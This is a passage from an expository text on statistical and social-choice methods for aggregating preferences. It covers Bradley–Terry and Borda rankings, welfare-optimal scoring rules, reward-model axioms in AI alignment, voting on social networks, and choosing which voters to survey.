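| a against b | 3 to 2 | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 10 to 1 | 91% | 83% |

The majority ranking is abc, but the fitted utilities are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, so b comes first. In this model, the gap in utility between two alternatives is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. b beat c 10 to 1, which suggests a gap of 2.3, while a beat both b and c 3 to 2, which suggests that a is only 0.4 above each. No set of utilities can produce all three gaps. The best fit reverses a's narrow lead over b to preserve most of b's large lead over c. If b had beaten c four times instead of ten, a and b would have tied.

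The fourth axiom, *separability*, requires that if two data sets each rank a above c, the pooled data do too. Suppose that a beats c by 6 to 4 in both data sets. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b beats a by 100 to 1. The estimate from each data set ranks a above c. But the pooled data strongly favour c over b and b over a, so the pooled estimate ranks c above a, which violates separability. Noothigattu and colleagues regard this behaviour as sensible, and I agree.

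This is compatible with the test that Conitzer and Sandholm used to rule out Copeland's rule, maximin and ranked pairs. The property they tested, which *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) calls consistency, concerns the whole outcome. Here the outcome is a complete set of utilities, and the two data sets give very different utilities that match only in placing a above c.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

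When the data compare every pair equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks alternatives by their total wins. At the maximum of the likelihood, each alternative's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the example above, alternative a won 6 comparisons, and the fitted probabilities also give 5 × 0.42 + 5 × 0.78 = 6. Because all pairs have the same number of comparisons, an alternative with a higher utility has more expected wins, and therefore more actual wins. If the comparisons come from complete rankings, an alternative's total wins are its Borda score.

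If we turn each of the 21 ballots from the first section into three pairwise comparisons, the fitted utility of b, the Borda winner, is about 0.06 above c's and 0.32 above a's. Yet c beats both rivals by majority. Maximum likelihood can therefore depart from the majority ranking even when every pair is compared equally often. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled data sets with three alternatives and a majority ranking, and found that Bradley–Terry failed to return that ranking in 16.6 percent of cases and Thurstone's model in 17.8 percent. For the Borda rule, the exact share of failures is one sixth.

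Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what this means when voters differ in ways that the model leaves out. They study *reward models*, which score a language model's possible responses and are usually fitted to comparisons pooled from many people. They prove that with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores follow the Borda order, whatever the hidden differences between people. An analyst who means to estimate a common utility is therefore in effect holding a Borda election, so people who know this can gain from misreporting their preferences.

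The Borda order agrees with the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across alternatives, except for unusual distributions. The two orders can differ when a minority has much more at stake. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from rich families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. Suppose that 80 percent of users are rich, and that the information lowers each rich student's utility by 1 and raises each poor student's by 20. Including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but an answer that includes it loses 80 percent of comparisons with one that doesn't.

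If poor students instead gained only 2 units, including the information would lower average utility by 0.4, but every comparison would still have the same result. So no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone. The villagers example raised the same problem of strength of preference, but here the analyst also does not know which voters belong to which group.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of utilities for each alternative, for example with a version of Thurstone's model that gives each alternative its own variance. A cautious analyst can then rank alternatives by a low percentile instead of the mean, which penalizes those that some people strongly dislike. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses. People had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A standard reward model scored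 the harmful response higher in 25.1 percent of pairs where the prompt was designed to elicit one. Ranking by the first percentile reduced this to 20.3 percent with normal distributions and 13.4 percent with a more flexible kind of distribution. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to about 66 percent.

### Which voting rules maximize welfare?

If a group wants the highest total utility but has only rankings, it can choose the alternative with the highest expected total given those rankings. Boutilier and colleagues showed that a positional scoring rule does this when each voter's utilities come independently from the same distribution and that distribution treats all alternatives alike. The rule scores an alternative that a voter ranks kth by the expected value of that voter's kth highest utility, then chooses the alternative with the highest total score.

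If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal rule is Borda. With three alternatives, the expected values of the highest, middle and lowest utilities are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are evenly spaced, and the same is true for any number of alternatives. Normal utilities also lead to Borda with three alternatives because the distribution is symmetric. Gumbel utilities have a longer right tail, so a first choice tends to be further above the second than the second is above the third. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, second place should be worth 0.415 for Gumbel utilities and 1/3 for exponential utilities, compared with 0.5 under Borda.

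These differences can decide an election. Among the 21 voters, a wins if second place is worth less than 1/6 of a point, c wins if it is worth between 1/6 and 1/3, and b wins if it is worth more. Who should win thus depends on how much better people's first choices are than their second choices, which their rankings do not record.

The assumption that the distribution treats all alternatives alike is strong. It implies impartial culture, which Boutilier and colleagues call unrealistic. The assumption could describe what we know before seeing any votes, but an analyst who has fitted a model with unequal means already knows more. Boutilier and colleagues therefore also developed a method that uses sampled utilities to find a good scoring rule for any distribution.

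Without any assumption about how utilities are distributed, a rule that uses only rankings can guarantee very little about the total utility of the alternative it selects. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and each voter divides one unit of utility among them. Half the voters rank a first, half rank b first, and the rule selects a. Those who rank b first might give it the whole unit, while those who rank a first are almost indifferent and give every alternative about a tenth. The total utility of b is then about 11 times that of a.

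A group may also care about how utility is distributed. José Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Rosa Ferrer showed in 2011 that Borda maximizes expected total utility when utilities are independent and uniform. They also studied rules that maximize the utility of the worst-off or best-off voter. No scoring rule is exactly optimal for either of these last two goals, because each depends on one voter's utility, not on a sum over voters.

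Armstrong and Mattei (*Optimal Voting*, 2026) extended the approach to a family of welfare measures called *power means*, which includes the average utility and the *Nash welfare*, or geometric mean. They proved that for each measure in the family, apart from the two extremes, some scoring rule is close to optimal in a large electorate. The rule gives each position the expected transformed utility of the alternative ranked there. For Nash welfare, the transformation is the logarithm, which makes low utilities matter more. With three alternatives and uniform utilities, second place should be worth 2/3 of a point if first place is worth one and last place zero. As the measure puts more weight on the worst-off voters, the optimal rule approaches veto, provided utilities cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. As it puts more weight on the best-off, the rule approaches plurality.

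In simulations with 100 voters and 20 alternatives, none of the standard scoring rules did well for every welfare measure. Armstrong and Mattei also tried cases that their theorems do not cover. With Plackett-Luce utilities, the best scores moved gradually away from the formula as the alternatives became less equal. The differences were much larger when voters and alternatives had random positions in a space and voters preferred nearby alternatives. Voters' utilities are not independent here, because an alternative near the centre is good for most voters. Borda was still close to the best scoring rule when the positions were spread evenly over a cube.

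### When attributes determine the utilities

In the maximum likelihood results above, each alternative can have its own utility. But reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate utilities from attributes. The simplest reward model uses a weighted sum of the attributes, with the same weights for everyone and no δ. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting such a model by maximum likelihood, or by any of a large class of other methods, can reverse even a unanimous preference.

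*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler construction with only four alternatives. In the following version, three people rank four responses scored for helpfulness and safety. Two people care only about helpfulness and rank the responses dcab. The third cares only about safety and ranks them abcd.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted utility |
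|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | −0.02 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 10 | −40 | 0.41 |
| d | 50 | −100 | 0.87 |

All three people rank a above b, and a is better on both attributes. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives helpfulness a weight of −0.006 and safety a weight of −0.012, so b gets a higher utility than a, and the fitted order is dcba. If each response had its own utility, the fit to the same comparisons would put a above b, because a wins five of them and b wins two.

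The people split two to one on each of the other five pairs. The likelihood is highest when c and d are moderately above a and b, with d not too far above c. Two weights are just enough to achieve this, but both must be negative. The comparison between a and b has little influence because their attributes are so similar that even large changes in the weights would barely change the fitted probability.

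Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can also occur with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. The fitted weights do respect every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in the space of attributes evenly and the two alternatives in each comparison are always equally far apart. They can still contradict the majority ranking, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following it is always desirable. If two groups with opposing priorities are almost equal in size, a tiny shift in their shares would switch the majority ranking from one group's to the other's.

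Ge and colleagues propose changing the rule instead. Their method fills the ranking from the top down. Each place goes to the alternative with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. In the example, the method returns dcab, which is also the majority ranking. The method requires each voter's ranking to be one that some set of weights can produce, which is doubtful for real people.

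Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this requirement by adding a separate correction to each alternative's utility, much like δ in a GRUM. They calculate the smallest total correction that makes the utilities respect unanimous preferences and, where there are no cycles, majority preferences. But a new response has no correction, so only the weights can be used to score it. They therefore developed a second method that also penalizes the weights for each preference they reverse. On a data set with separate judgments from each person, its weights violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a Bradley–Terry fit, a modest improvement that left many violations.

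## Votes correlated through a social network

People discuss candidates before they vote, so friends' votes agree more often than independent votes would. A *social network* represents these discussions as a graph. Each voter is a point, and an *edge* joins two voters who may influence each other. Two voters joined by an edge are *neighbours*, and a voter's *degree* is her number of neighbours. The models in this section assume that one alternative, or one ranking, is correct. They are used to study whether it can still be identified from the votes, and whether the vote counter should take the network into account.

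### When the network drops out

Conitzer (2012), in *Should social network structure be taken into account in elections?*, argued that the best rule ignores the network. Suppose that there are two alternatives and that the probability of a profile is a product with one factor per voter. Voter v's factor may depend on her vote Aᵥ, her neighbours' votes N and the correct alternative c. Conitzer assumes that it splits into two parts, g(Aᵥ | c) and h(Aᵥ, N). The first represents her tendency to vote for the correct alternative, and the second represents how her vote fits with her neighbours' votes. The likelihood of c is then

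∏ g(Aᵥ | c) h(Aᵥ, N) = ∏ g(Aᵥ | c) × ∏ h(Aᵥ, N).

The last product does not depend on which alternative is correct, so it cannot affect which one has the higher likelihood. The remaining factors give the likelihood for independent voters. If g is the same for every voter and favours the correct alternative, the maximum likelihood rule is simple majority.

This is surprising, because two friends who agree would seem to provide less evidence than two strangers who agree. Suppose g is 0.6 for the correct alternative and 0.4 for the other, and h is 2 when two friends agree and 1 when they differ. Two votes for a are then 0.72/0.32 = 2.25 times as likely if a is correct as if b is, exactly as for two independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. But g is no longer the probability that a voter is right. Once we scale the probabilities to add up to one, each friend is right 63 percent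 of the time, and this extra accuracy exactly offsets the correlation between their votes.

If half the time one friend copies the other, and otherwise they judge independently with 60 percent accuracy, both are right with probability 0.48 and both are wrong with probability 0.28. When they agree, the odds that they are right are therefore only 1.71 to 1. This model still fits Conitzer's form, but g must favour the truth by 1.31 to 1 for each friend, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a voter without friends. Each friend's vote should therefore have about two thirds the weight of an isolated voter's. So "one person, one vote" requires both that h does not depend on the truth and that g does not depend on a voter's place in the network.

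### Independent conversations

Conitzer proposed a second model in 2013 in which the network does matter. Every pair of neighbours has one conversation, which favours the correct alternative with probability p > 1/2, independently of all other conversations. Each voter then votes for the alternative favoured in most of her conversations. Every voter has an odd number of neighbours, to avoid ties. The votes of two neighbours are correlated because both depend on the conversation between them. The person counting the votes knows the network but not how the conversations came out.

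In Conitzer's main example, eight people form two separate *cliques* of four, groups in which everyone talks to everyone else. Another eight sit around a wheel, where each talks to the two people beside her and the one opposite. Everyone in the cliques votes for a, and everyone on the wheel votes for b. The vote is tied at eight each, and every voter has had three conversations.

To calculate the likelihoods, we count the ways the conversations could have produced these votes. A member of a clique votes for a as long as at most one of her three conversations favours b, so no two conversations that favour b can share a participant. These conversations therefore form a *matching*, a set of edges with no shared endpoint, and we need to count the matchings of each size. The same applies to the wheel with a and b exchanged.

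| Conversations against the group's vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways in the two cliques | 1 | 12 | 42 | 36 | 9 |
| Ways on the wheel | 1 | 12 | 42 | 44 | 7 |

If a is correct, the probability that both cliques vote for a is p¹² + 12p¹¹(1 − p) + 42p¹⁰(1 − p)² + 36p⁹(1 − p)³ + 9p⁸(1 − p)⁴. If b is correct, we exchange p and 1 − p. We use the same method for the wheel, then multiply the results for the two groups to get the likelihood of the whole profile.

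| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cliques' votes if a is correct | 0.0873 | 0.820 |
| Wheel's votes if a is correct | 0.00499 | 8.15 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Whole profile if a is correct** | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.68 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cliques' votes if b is correct | 0.00471 | 8.88 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Wheel's votes if b is correct | 0.0916 | 0.823 |
| **Whole profile if b is correct** | 4.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.31 × 10⁻⁸ |

The cliques' alternative is more likely at p = 0.6 and the wheel's at p = 0.9, and the switch occurs at about p = 0.754. When conversations are very reliable, the votes of the group that is right are easy to explain, so the comparison depends on which group could more easily have been wrong. The most likely way for a group to be wrong has four conversations for the truth and eight against it. The cliques allow nine such arrangements and the wheel seven, so the cliques are more likely to be wrong. When conversations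 are less reliable, arrangements with three conversations for the truth matter more, and the wheel has more of those.

A voter's correct weight therefore depends on p as well as on her position in the network, so no measure of position alone can determine it. But the network provides little evidence in this example, with odds of only 1.01 to 1 in favour of a at p = 0.6 and 1.09 to 1 in favour of b at p = 0.9. Two newcomers who had one conversation with each other and both voted for b would shift the odds towards b by a factor of 1.5 at p = 0.6 and 9 at p = 0.9.

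### Why the likelihood is hard to compute

A network with 100 edges has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of conversation results, too many to list. Conitzer proved that computing the likelihood is *#P-hard*, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. He starts with the problem of counting the ways to pair up all the members of two equal-sized groups when only some pairs are allowed. Finding one such pairing is easy, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting them all is #P-complete. From any case of this problem, Conitzer constructs a network and a profile in which each pairing corresponds to one possible set of conversation results. These sets all have the same probability, so anyone who could compute the likelihood could count the pairings by dividing the likelihood by that probability.

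The theorem does not prove that it is hard to tell which alternative has the higher likelihood, although later papers sometimes describe it that way. In the networks used for the proof, the number of conversations that favor a given alternative is the same in every possible set of results. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore easy to calculate, even though the likelihoods themselves are not.

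We can also easily find the most probable combination of a correct alternative and a set of conversation results. For each alternative, we look for the most probable results that would produce the observed votes. This is a matching problem with limits on how many edges each voter may have, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time, even if some conversations are more reliable than others. The answer can differ from the maximum likelihood alternative because this method doesn't account for how many other sets of results are nearly as probable. For the cliques and the wheel, the two alternatives tie at every p, because whichever one we assume is correct, the most probable results have 16 conversations favoring it and eight against it.

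### Random utilities on a network

Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, extended the model to rankings of any number of alternatives. They looked for rules that are accurate in the limit on every network, rather than the best rule for a known network, so that nobody needs to know who talks to whom.

In their model, each alternative a has a true quality μ(a), and the correct ranking sorts the alternatives by quality. Each conversation e produces an estimate X(e, a) of every alternative's quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and variance ν². Voter v gives each of her conversations a weight wᵥ(e), with weights adding up to one, and calculates

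Yᵥ(a) = Σ wᵥ(e) X(e, a).

She then ranks the alternatives by Yᵥ. Taken alone, each voter follows Thurstone's model with noise of variance ν² Σ wᵥ(e)². If she weights her d conversations equally, the variance is ν²/d, so voters with more conversations are more accurate. If ν = 1 and a's quality is one unit higher than b's, a voter ranks a above b 76 percent of the time after one conversation, 92 percent after four and 98 percent after nine. Two neighbours who each have d conversations share one of them, so their noise has a correlation of 1/d.

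#### The theorem for equal variances

Let Δ be a positive lower bound on the difference in quality between any two alternatives. Procaccia and his coauthors require that, for every voter whose degree d exceeds some constant,

Σ wᵥ(e)² ≤ Δ²/(8ν² ln d).

Under this condition, three kinds of rule are accurate in the limit on every network:

- rules that always return the majority ranking when it is complete and acyclic, such as Kemeny's and Copeland's, which we can call *pairwise-majority rules*;
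- positional scoring rules that give strictly more points for each higher place, such as Borda;
- the rule that returns the most frequent ranking.

The condition on the weights is mild. With equal weights, the left side is 1/d, and if Δ and ν are both 1, the condition holds for every degree of 27 or more. It fails for a voter who has hundreds of conversations but gives half her weight to one of them. The condition is probably stronger than necessary, because even a conversation that decides someone's vote can influence only one other voter.

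A dense network can correlate the votes of every pair of voters, which makes the proof difficult. The proof therefore divides voters into two groups by their number of connections, with the cutoff at n^(3/4), or about 32,000 in an electorate of a million.

A voter below the threshold is correlated with at most 32,000 others, or 3 percent of the electorate, and this percentage approaches zero as n grows. Even a voter who has only one conversation is more likely than not to rank a above b, by a margin that does not depend on n. If there are many low-degree voters, a's expected lead among them therefore grows faster than the random variation in that lead, so a is almost certainly ahead.

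Voters above the degree threshold may be correlated with every other voter, but they very rarely make mistakes. The condition on the weights ensures that a voter of degree d ranks b above a with probability at most a constant times 1/d². In an electorate of a million, the expected number of such mistakes by voters with degrees above 32,000 is at most about that constant divided by 1,000. As n grows, the probability that every high-degree voter ranks the pair correctly approaches 1.

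Correlation does little harm in this model, because the conversations that make voters dependent also make them better informed. The requirement that points strictly decrease still matters. Suppose a, b and c have qualities 3, 2 and 1, ν = 1, and everyone belongs to one huge clique except one person, who talks to a single member of it. The clique's members almost certainly all submit abc. Under plurality, only the outsider's ballot can then separate b from c. However large the electorate, she ranks c first about 5 percent of the time, and plurality then returns acb. The winner is still a, so this failure matters only if the group needs the full ranking.

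#### Unequal variances

Conversations may be more informative about some alternatives than others, for example when one candidate has a long record and another is new to politics. Procaccia and his coauthors let the variance differ between alternatives and conversations, as long as it stays below a fixed bound. Pairwise-majority rules remain accurate in the limit under the same condition on the weights. The difference between two normal estimates is normal, and its mean is positive when the first alternative is better, so each voter is more likely than not to rank any pair correctly, whatever the variances are.

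Borda and the most frequent ranking lose their guarantee. In the counterexample for Borda, a, b and c have qualities 9, 7 and 3, and the estimates have standard deviations of 17, 2 and 1. The network is a *star*, in which one central voter talks to all the others and each of the others talks only to the central voter.

| | Probability | | Expected Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above b | 0.55 | a | 1.18 |
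| a above c | 0.64 | b | 1.42 |
| b above c | 0.96 | c | 0.40 |

In a large electorate, alternative *a* beats both rivals by majority, but *b* wins under Borda. Voters' estimates of *a*'s quality vary so much that many rank it last, while nearly all rank *b* above *c*. So *a* does not position-dominate *b*, even though *a* has the highest quality.

In the counterexample for the most frequent ranking, a, b and c have qualities of 9, 6 and 5 and standard deviations of 18, 20 and 10. The estimates of c vary least, so c tends to fall between the other two. An outer voter submits acb with probability 0.24 and the correct ranking, abc, with probability 0.17.

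The noise causes these failures, not the network, because the outer voters' conversations are independent and so are their votes. Borda would do better with more conversation. If each voter averaged 100 conversations with the noise of the first counterexample, a would get 1.88 points and b 1.12. The advantage of pairwise-majority rules also depends on the noise, because with skewed noise the alternative with the higher mean can lose most comparisons, and these rules would then return the wrong order.

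### When friends share more than a conversation

One person's conversations are unlikely to be independent, since someone who has made up her mind will probably say much the same thing to all her friends. Procaccia and his coauthors therefore also considered a model that gives opinions to voters instead of to conversations. Suppose that each voter on a star starts with her own noisy opinion. Every outer voter then adopts the central voter's initial opinion, while the central voter averages the initial opinions of all the others. The outer votes are now identical and may well be wrong, so no reasonable rule that treats voters alike can be accurate in the limit. But if the network is known, the best rule can return the central voter's ballot even when everyone else disagrees with it, because the averaging makes that ballot reliable.

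Pivato gives a condition that rules this out, without modelling how neighbours influence each other. If only neighbours' errors are correlated, the average covariance in his theorem approaches zero whenever the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the electorate. For example, if a million people are each perfectly correlated with 150 others and uncorrelated with everyone else, the effective sample size is still about 6,600. A few people can have enormous numbers of contacts, as in many real networks, provided the average stays low. Correlations can also extend to friends of friends if they weaken quickly enough with distance.

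Pivato allows any dependence between neighbours' votes but excludes dense networks such as a single large clique, while Procaccia and his coauthors allow any network but only one kind of dependence. Pivato also assumes that each voter's expected vote points to the correct outcome, which is false for Borda in the counterexample above.

### Does the truth cluster?

A network could also help if people who are right were connected differently from people who are wrong. Doucette, Hosseini and colleagues assume in *Voting with Social Networks* that it is easier to convince a friend of something true than of something false. They keep the form of Conitzer's first model but let h depend on the truth, so that two neighbours are more likely to agree on the correct alternative than on the wrong one. The likelihood then depends on how many votes each alternative receives and how many *concordant edges*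 it has, which are edges between two voters who both chose it.

If one alternative leads in both counts, it has the higher likelihood. If the counts disagree, which alternative has the higher likelihood depends on how strongly each kind of evidence favours the truth, which the analyst does not know. In the longer version of the paper, *Inferring True Voting Outcomes in Homophilic Social Networks*, Doucette, Tsang and colleagues treat all possible strengths as equally plausible beforehand and work out which of the two leads is more likely to be due to chance.

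Suppose that ten people vote 6 to 4 for b, but a has six concordant edges because its four supporters all know one another, while b has only two. The votes alone give a probability of 0.73 that b is correct, and the edges alone give a probability of 0.91 that a is correct. Multiplying the odds gives almost 4 to 1 in favour of a, even though most people voted for b.

The two papers report tests of the idea on simulated opinions. In the longer paper's main experiments, between zero and 20 of 40 voters started with the correct opinion, and up to 30 changes of opinion followed. At each step, a voter who was wrong was more likely to change her mind if more of her friends were right, while a voter who was right had a small constant chance of changing hers. The table shows the largest improvement in accuracy over majority rule for any combination of settings, in percentage points.

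| Network | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Random connections | 15 |
| A few highly connected voters | 24 |
| Random one-way influence | 18 |
| Hierarchy, with influence flowing downwards | 3 |
| Hierarchy, with influence flowing upwards | 86 |
| Mixture modelled on the internet | 22 |
| Workers in a Zambian tailor shop | 37 |

These gains are best cases, and they appear in settings where the correct opinion has spread far enough to form clusters but not far enough to win the vote easily. Elsewhere the two methods mostly do equally well. In the ordinary hierarchy, majority rule was better in most settings, by as much as 12 points, because a few early members with the wrong opinion can mislead everyone below them. The tailor shop is a real network that the anthropologist Bruce Kapferer recorded, but the opinions on it were simulated, as they were on the other networks.

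The simulated process also favours the truth by design, so Doucette and colleagues describe the experiments mainly as a sanity check. They proved that in large networks, counting concordant edges is about as accurate as counting votes if voters are equally likely to be connected whether they are right or wrong. The network helps only when voters who are right are more tightly clustered than voters who are wrong.

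The example that opens their earlier paper violates this condition. A clique of four people believes the wrong answer, and eight outsiders, each connected only to members of the clique, believe the right one. After talking to their neighbours, the outsiders may give in and produce a large majority for the wrong answer. Counting concordant edges would not help here. Even before anyone talks, the wrong answer has six concordant edges and the correct one has none, although the correct answer leads by eight votes to four. An analyst who does not know whether truth or error spreads more easily cannot tell whether a cluster of agreeing voters is evidence for or against their answer, and the votes from one election are not enough to find out.

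Their extension to more than two alternatives assumes that one is correct and the others are equally wrong, and that each voter names just one. They leave ranked ballots to future work.

### Imitation, delegation and the order of speaking

The recent paper *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* describes how opinions change over time, which the models above leave out. In its model, α voters always support the correct alternative and β always support the wrong one. The others repeatedly copy someone chosen at random from the whole electorate. In the long run, each of them is right with probability α/(α + β). As their number grows, the share who are right follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β instead of settling on one value. The self-reinforcing urn described earlier gives the same distribution when it starts with α balls of one kind and β of the other.

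With three committed voters for the correct alternative and two for the wrong one, a single voter is right 60 percent of the time, and the majority in a very large electorate is right 69 percent of the time. With 30 and 20 committed voters, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. The majority's accuracy in a large electorate therefore depends on the number of committed voters, and adding more imitators does not bring it closer to certainty. The paper also proves that, with more than two alternatives, majority and plurality are more accurate than a single voter if most committed voters support the correct one. These results assume that everyone can copy everyone else. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* studies a similar campaign on networks where who talks to whom also affects how votes are correlated.

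Voters can also delegate their votes instead of copying opinions. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) models an election in which each person may delegate her vote to someone she knows, who may delegate it again. A common signal affects everyone's chance of being right, and the votes cast are independent given that signal. In such a model, delegating to people who are right more often can make the group less accurate. Suppose the signal is helpful 80 percent of the time. The first kind of voter is right with probability 0.95 when it is helpful and 0.3 when it is misleading, for an average of 0.82. The second kind is right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, for an average of 0.68. In a large group of the first kind, the majority is right only when the signal is helpful, whereas in a large group of the second kind, the majority is almost always right.

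The order in which people speak matters too, since later speakers can learn from earlier ones. *Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard* (2025) considers people who each have private evidence about a yes-or-no question and announce their opinions one at a time. Choosing the order that best helps people learn the truth is NP-hard, even for an organizer who knows the whole network.

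### If there is no true ranking

Every model in this section assumes a truth that all voters are trying to find. Conitzer assumes that there is a correct alternative, and Procaccia and his coauthors assume that each alternative has a quality that is the same for everyone. If voters instead have different tastes, accuracy in the limit has no meaning.

The advice about weights doesn't carry over either. Suppose that 30 neighbours all oppose a new road because it would run past their houses. An analyst who wants to know whether the road will reduce traffic has reason to count their agreement as less than 30 independent opinions, since it may largely reflect one shared conversation. But if the question is whether they want the road, their friendships are no reason to count any of them for less, because all 30 will have to live with it. On the star network, returning the central voter's ballot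 is the best way to find a truth that she has learned from everyone else, but using that rule to settle a conflict of tastes would make her a dictator.

If each voter is correlated with only a small share of a large electorate, the share of voters who rank a above b will be close to its expected value, whether the rankings express judgements or tastes. But the argument for high-degree voters assumes that everyone is estimating the same quality, so that a voter who averages hundreds of estimates gets close to the truth. If she averages hundreds of friends' tastes instead, she only gets close to their average taste, which may be far from both the electorate's and her own.

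## Choosing which voters to ask: attributes or network ties

A company with a million customers usually cannot collect a ranking from each of them, so it has to choose whom to ask. The standard method is to choose people at random, which requires no model. When the population is large, the error depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the population's size. Some researchers try to get the same accuracy from fewer respondents by choosing them based on their attributes, while others choose them based on their friendships.

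The possible gain depends on how well attributes or friendships predict rankings. In the earlier example of city and rural voters, the gain is small. Polling equal numbers from each group estimates how many people place a above b as precisely as polling about 6 percent more people at random.

### Asking the most informative voter

Azari Soufiani and colleagues choose voters one at a time. They assume the analyst knows everyone's attributes and already has rankings from a few randomly chosen people. The procedure then repeats three steps.

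1. Fit the GRUM to the rankings collected so far, which gives estimates of the intrinsic utilities δ and the attribute effects B.
2. For each voter not yet asked, use her attributes to calculate how much information her ranking should add.
3. Ask the voter with the highest score, add her ranking to the data, and return to step 1.

The second step uses *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values. With several parameters, it is a matrix whose inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates. Nobody knows a voter's ranking before asking her, so the program simulates rankings from the fitted model and averages over them.

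A matrix has to become a single score before we can compare voters. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested three ways of doing this.

- *D-optimality* picks the voter who makes the determinant of the information matrix largest. This minimizes the volume of the region of plausible parameter values.
- *E-optimality* picks the voter who makes the smallest eigenvalue largest. This improves the estimate of whichever combination of parameters is least certain.
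- Their own *pairwise criterion* divides the estimated difference in δ between two alternatives by its standard error, and does this for every pair. It picks the voter who most raises the lowest of these ratios, so it concentrates on the pair whose order is most in doubt.

The criteria can disagree, as in the following example. Suppose there are two alternatives, a and b, and Gumbel noise, and that for a voter with attribute x, the mean utility of a exceeds that of b by δ + Bx. Earlier answers provide 3 units of information about δ and 5 about B, and the two estimates are uncorrelated and close to zero. We can ask a voter with x = 0 or one with x = 2.

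| After asking | Voter with x = 0 | Voter with x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 16.25 | 19.25 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 3.25 | 3.16 |
| Standard error of δ | 0.555 | 0.558 |

D-optimality selects the voter with x = 2 because her answer gives information about B as well as δ. The other two criteria select the voter with x = 0, whose answer depends on δ alone. If we had 5 units of information about δ and 3 about B, E-optimality would select the voter with x = 2, but the pairwise criterion would still select the voter with x = 0.

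The pairwise criterion therefore favours people whose attributes are near zero, and where zero is depends on how the analyst coded the attributes. E-optimality depends on the units, so measuring age in decades instead of years can change which people it selects. Moving the zero or changing the units does not affect D-optimality.

The published formula for the pairwise criterion also contains an error. The variance of the difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, but the formula adds twice the covariance. For two estimates with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the correct result is 1 and the formula gives 3. This may be only a misprint, but if the program contained the same error, the experiments tested a different criterion from the one described.

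Azari Soufiani and colleagues define a similar criterion for predicting individuals' rankings, which uses each person's mean utilities instead of δ and averages over the population. It is usually too hard to compute, so they used the δ version in these tests too.

### Does it beat asking at random?

The two simulated data sets each had 100 voters. In one, the intrinsic utilities differed little between alternatives and the noise variance was 1. In the other, the differences were ten times as large and the noise variance was 1/4. Azari Soufiani and colleagues measured the Kendall correlation between the estimated and true rankings for every number of respondents from 1 to 100.

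They also used the sushi survey. Its true parameters are unknown, so they treated the estimates from 1,000 of the 5,000 respondents as the truth.

| Test | Methods, best first | Differences significant at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Collective ranking, small intrinsic differences | No clear order | None |
| Collective ranking, large intrinsic differences | E-optimality, pairwise, random, D-optimality | E-optimality and pairwise over random, with 34 to 44 respondents |
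| Individual rankings, small intrinsic differences | Pairwise, E-optimality level with random, D-optimality | E-optimality over D-optimality, with 24 or 25 respondents |
| Individual rankings, large intrinsic differences | E-optimality, pairwise, random, D-optimality | E-optimality over D-optimality, with 29 to 42 respondents |
| Collective ranking, sushi | None worked well | None reported |
| Individual rankings, sushi | Pairwise, the others about level | None |

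In the simulations, all the methods must give the same result at 100 respondents, because the sample then includes everyone. Any advantage must therefore appear at moderate sample sizes, as it did here. But the evidence for an advantage is weak, because with four methods and 100 sample sizes to compare, some ranges of sample sizes would pass a 90 percent test by chance, and neighbouring sample sizes share most of their data.

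Azari Soufiani and colleagues were surprised that D-optimality did worse than asking voters at random. As the example above suggests, one reason may be that D-optimality uses questions to estimate B when the goal is to order the values of δ. This cannot be the whole explanation, since D-optimality also did worst at predicting individual rankings, which depend on B.

In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) choose both whom to ask and what to ask to get the most information per dollar. They timed 408 online workers who ranked New York hotels. A full ranking took about 5.3 seconds per hotel, so ranking ten hotels took as long as five comparisons of two hotels, but gave the order of all 45 pairs.

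They then simulated a group of five decision-makers. The program had to predict the group's choice by questioning 20 other people on a budget of 90 cents. D-optimality, E-optimality and a pairwise criterion did about equally well, and all three beat random questions. The pairwise criterion reached a given accuracy with 20 percent less money under a plurality-based rule and 23.5 percent less under a Borda-based one.

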